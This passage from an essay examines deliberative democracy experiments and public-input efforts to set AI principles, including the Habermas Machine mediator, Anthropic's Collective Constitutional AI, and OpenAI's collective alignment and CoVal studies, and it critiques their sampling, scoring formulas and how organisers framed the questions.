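The two sides sometimes moved closer without compromising. Democratic opposition to admitting fewer refugees also rose, from 58% to 75%, so the gap narrowed only because Republicans moved further in the same direction. On economic policy, participants moved to the right overall, and Democrats' support for the most ambitious plans to redistribute wealth fell sharply. The gap over a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment in infrastructure and renewable energy, didn't narrow. But NORC's *America in One Room* reports that Democrats' feelings towards Republicans warmed by 13 points,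 and Republicans' towards Democrats by 14.

Most of the change in policy views did not last. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed both groups again ten months later. The participants had moved much of the way back to their original positions, and the long-term effect seemed to disappear when they were compared with the control group.

A year after the weekend, participants intended to vote for Joe Biden over Donald Trump by a surprising 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 points in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues think the weekend made people more engaged with politics, since participants followed the campaign more closely and knew more about who controlled Congress. The researchers found no sign that the gap came from people dropping out of the surveys. Even so, the effect is very large for one weekend, and all the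 participants had been willing to travel to Dallas to discuss politics. Greater engagement also doesn't show that participants agreed more.

Fishkin and colleagues argue that it hardly matters if people's views drift back, because the purpose is to learn what they would recommend when the arguments are fresh in their minds. This is a good answer when a country needs to make one decision, as Ireland did, but it is less reassuring when voters must keep paying for a goal over twenty years.

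### The Habermas Machine

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, used a computer program as a mediator. They named it after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reasoned together under ideal conditions would come to agree. Groups usually had five members, who never spoke to one another and spent about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

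1. Each member writes a short opinion in private.
2. A language model, a program that generates text, drafts many statements meant to win the whole group's support.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose what to show the group.
4. The members rank the statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks a winner.
5. Each member criticises the winner in private. The program drafts revised statements in response, and the members rank those too.
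6. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

Arrow's theorem applies to this voting rule, as it does to all others, but the rule prevents similar drafts from splitting the vote. Suppose three members like draft A and two like draft B, and the program also writes two near-copies of A. If each of A's supporters ranks a different version first, B wins a simple count of first choices with two votes to one for each version of A, even though three of the five members prefer any version of A to B.

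The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. In one of them, 75 groups compared the program's statements with a human mediator's and preferred the program's 56% of the time. The researchers had picked each mediator at random from the participants, trained them and offered them a bonus for winning. Outside judges also found the program's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, so the program's narrow win doesn't show that it would beat a professional mediator.

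People's own positions also moved closer together, which is a stronger result. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the smaller side's share of the group from the larger side's. A group that splits three to two scores 20, and one that splits four to one scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, roughly as if one person in every five groups had joined the larger side. In the first set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions with no mediator, and their agreement did not change.

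A human mediator seems to work too. In an exploratory analysis, movement was similar in rounds where the human mediator's statement had won. The benefit may therefore come from private mediation itself, in which case the program's main advantage would be that it writes a statement in seconds and could serve many groups at once.

The researchers then recruited a representative sample of 200 people for three weekly online sessions in 2023. The share who wanted to reduce the prison population rose from 60% to 75%, and the share who wanted to make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Views on Brexit didn't change. Unlike Ireland's assembly, these sessions included no expert evidence, and the program doesn't check facts, so a group that starts with a false belief may agree on it.

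Members of these groups also miss the chance to get to know each other, whereas the Americans who warmed to their opponents had spent days with them in person. Tessler and colleagues accept that their method may lose something as a result. CACM's *Computation and Deliberation* argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic debate.

### Public principles for an AI system

Anthropic trains its AI system, Claude, to follow a "constitution", a set of written principles. In 2023 the company worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, to find out what the public would put in one. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, who report the work in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), recruited 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. They accepted only people who had read about or discussed AI programs such as ChatGPT, because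 participants in trial runs had been confused.

Participants used Polis, a website where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates and anything they judged hateful, irrelevant or impossible to carry out, which left 275. Polis then divided the participants into two groups based on their votes.

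To choose principles, Huang and colleagues took the proportion of each group that was likely to agree with a statement and multiplied these proportions together. They kept statements that scored at least about 0.723. The table uses invented figures, and its larger group contains three-quarters of the participants.

| Statement | Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | All participants agreeing | Score | Result |
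|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 85% | 88.75% | 0.765 | Kept |
| Second | 98% | 65% | 89.75% | 0.637 | Dropped |

The second statement has more supporters, but the formula rejects it because over a third of the smaller group doesn't support it. This protects the smaller group from principles that only the larger one wants. But the result depends on how the software divides people. If 90% of every group agrees with a statement, it passes with two groups, scoring 0.81, but fails with four, scoring 0.66. The result also depends on the cut-off, which Huang and colleagues set so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

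*Collective Constitutional AI*, Anthropic's own account, reports that about half of the public's ideas overlapped with the company's existing constitution. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and on helping people with disabilities. The groups split over how to weigh individual against collective interests. The rejected statements included one that put the common good ahead of individual preferences and rights, and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

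Anthropic trained one small model on the public's constitution and another on the company's own constitution. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics tests, and users found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias on a test of social stereotypes. Both models were experimental, but Anthropic later took a principle on respect for disability rights from the exercise and added it to the constitution for its Claude 3 models.

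### OpenAI's study and its sequel

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, asked people to judge examples instead of principles. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each saw between 5 and 20 requests on which people might reasonably differ. They ranked four responses to each request and explained their ranking. OpenAI then had one of its models rank the same responses according to the Model Spec, the document that sets out how its systems should behave.

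The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They agreed most on honesty, fairness and objectivity. The disagreements were mainly over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure is hard to interpret because it depends on the model's reading of a document that can be read in several ways.

OpenAI decided which of the resulting proposals to adopt. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), OpenAI clarified that its systems may write political material for a broad audience, whichever politician or party it concerns. Many participants also wanted political messages tailored to particular people, but OpenAI refused because of the risk of mass manipulation. It postponed a popular proposal to allow erotica for adults until it had better safeguards. These decisions may be sensible,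 but the public had only an advisory role in them.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) published the reasons behind the rankings. Participants had rated criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10 and could add their own. The researchers released a full set of about 15,000 criteria, many of which conflict, and a shorter set with up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each request.

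One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny (having several wives) in rural Senegal. In the full set, one criterion is to include relevant Islamic context and another is to avoid adding religious commentary. The short set includes neither. Its criteria are a neutral tone, cited facts, a mention of gender equality and simple analogies. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the short set often reflects the dominant views among their participants.

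They tested both sets on 982 people, including 297 who had not taken part before. People preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The short set predicted the crowd's overall ranking as well as the full one did. But this is a weak test of whether the short set left out anything important, since criteria that matter only to a minority would have little effect on the crowd's ranking.

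### Who took part and who chose the questions

A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate a national percentage to within about three points, so these exercises were large enough for that purpose but too small to gather views from every minority. A community that makes up 1% of the country would have about ten members in the sample, and there might be none who write well or speak up.

The larger difficulty is that each experiment restricted who could take part. The Habermas Machine's users all lived in the United Kingdom, and Anthropic's participants all lived in the United States and already knew something about AI. OpenAI included more countries, but a third of its participants lived in the United States and all of them had to read English. None of these samples represents the world's users. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* points out that few researchers have tested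 how well language models support deliberation, so the British results need repeating elsewhere.

Organisers also influenced every result by choosing what to ask. Ireland's parliament chose the assembly's subject. For the Habermas Machine, a language model generated thousands of questions and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments, which may have made agreement easier. OpenAI wrote both the requests and the responses. Its participants could write their own criteria, but nobody else rated those criteria. Participants also ranked the responses without having to weigh one principle against another, such as access to erotica against the safety of children.

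Anthropic's participants had more control because they could put statements to one another. But the organisers still excluded some statements, including "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model could not do this. The people who wrote such statements might have wanted the company to build a model that could. Anthropic published the excluded statements with its data, which at least lets others check these decisions.

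### Vague words and missing minorities

The public's constitution for Claude includes a principle of giving balanced and objective information that reflects all sides, which almost anyone can support. OpenAI's participants also supported objectivity, but they disagreed with the company's rules on political content and conspiracy theories, where applying the principle requires deciding what counts as balance. Much of the agreement on principles may therefore disappear when someone applies them.

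This objection has less force against the other experiments. Participants in Dallas rated specific proposals, and Irish voters knew what law the government intended to pass. The objection partly applies to the Habermas Machine. Tessler and colleagues say that people may endorse one of its statements because it describes their disagreement fairly, not because they share a view. But participants also rated their own positions on definite claims, such as that taxes are too high, and these ratings moved closer together, which can't be a result of vague wording in the group's statement.

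Removing divisive statements causes a different problem. Anthropic could leave liberty and the common good unranked in its constitution, but users will still ask Claude questions on which the two conflict. Claude's answers will then depend on other principles or on whatever it learned elsewhere in training, which gives the company more say over how to settle the conflict.

The scoring formula doesn't protect every minority either. Suppose 50 people in a group of 500 reject a statement that the other 450 accept. If 95% of the other group accepts it too, its score is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855, and it easily passes. The formula protects a minority only if the software has identified it as a separate group, and in this case the software found just two groups.

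According to a computer analysis of the text, the Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minority opinions more than proportional weight. On questions where a group began divided, the minority averaged 29% of members. Its opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 in the revised ones. Even so, the majority's side gained supporters more often than the minority's did.

### Standards for particular roles

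In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) doubt that anyone should combine preferences at all. AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values. Researchers in this field often treat a person's values as a utility function, then try to satisfy the combined preferences of many people. Tan and colleagues object that preferences change with the situation, may be incomplete, and are a poor guide to what is acceptable. For example, someone may prefer a flattering answer while believing that an adviser ought to be honest.

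"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake should help negotiate those standards. For example, a court interpreter should translate an insult accurately, even if everybody present would prefer something milder, and a tutor shouldn't write a pupil's essay, even if the pupil wants it. People who disagree about how important honesty is in general can agree on these duties, much as Sunstein's judges agree on a case without settling the theory. Different systems can then serve different purposes without sharing a single objective.

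This approach works best for roles that people already understand. General-purpose assistants are harder, because the same program may act as a tutor, a confidant and a legal adviser within an hour. Tan and colleagues suggest using the ideal of a good assistant as the standard, but people disagree about what a good assistant should refuse to do. A role's customary standards can also be unjust, as the duties of a wife were for centuries, so they need criticism from outside.

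Negotiation can favour the side with less to lose if talks fail. Suppose an employer and its job applicants negotiate rules for a program that screens applications. Without a deal, the employer can use whatever program it likes, while the applicants still need work, so they may accept almost anything. Somebody must also decide who has a stake. Separate standards still leave trade-offs between roles, since a hospital that pays for a better triage system has less to spend on translation. A defender of Harsanyi could add that if the hospital makes such choices consistently, they imply weights, whether or not anyone writes them down. Tan and colleagues would reply that rational choice doesn't require that kind of consistency. They present their proposal as a research programme and don't claim a decisive argument for it.

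### Fair principles

The philosopher Iason Gabriel also doubts that the task is to discover the true moral theory and build it into machines. He looks instead for principles that people can accept as fair even though their moral beliefs differ. One way to find them is to look for an overlapping consensus, perhaps on human rights. Another is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. A third is to combine people's actual views through voting or discussion.

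None of these approaches avoids the earlier disputes. Human rights leave open which right gives way when two conflict. Rawls and Harsanyi both imagined people choosing without knowing their place in society, but reached different principles. Voting needs a rule, and people can disagree about which rule is fair.

Huang and colleagues present their exercise as one possible approach to a fair process, because every participant had an equal chance to speak and vote. The participants did have equal votes, but they did not choose the rules for removing statements, the scoring formula or the cut-off. The designers of a process could hold most of the power even if everyone's vote counts equally.

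The people who lose also have to be persuaded that the process was fair. The organisers could ask those whose statements they dropped whether they accept the result, which is a harder test than asking everyone whether they like the principles that were kept. OpenAI did not take its final proposals back to its participants. Ireland put the question of repeal to all voters, and the main campaign against it conceded defeat the next day, while insisting that a majority could not make abortion right.
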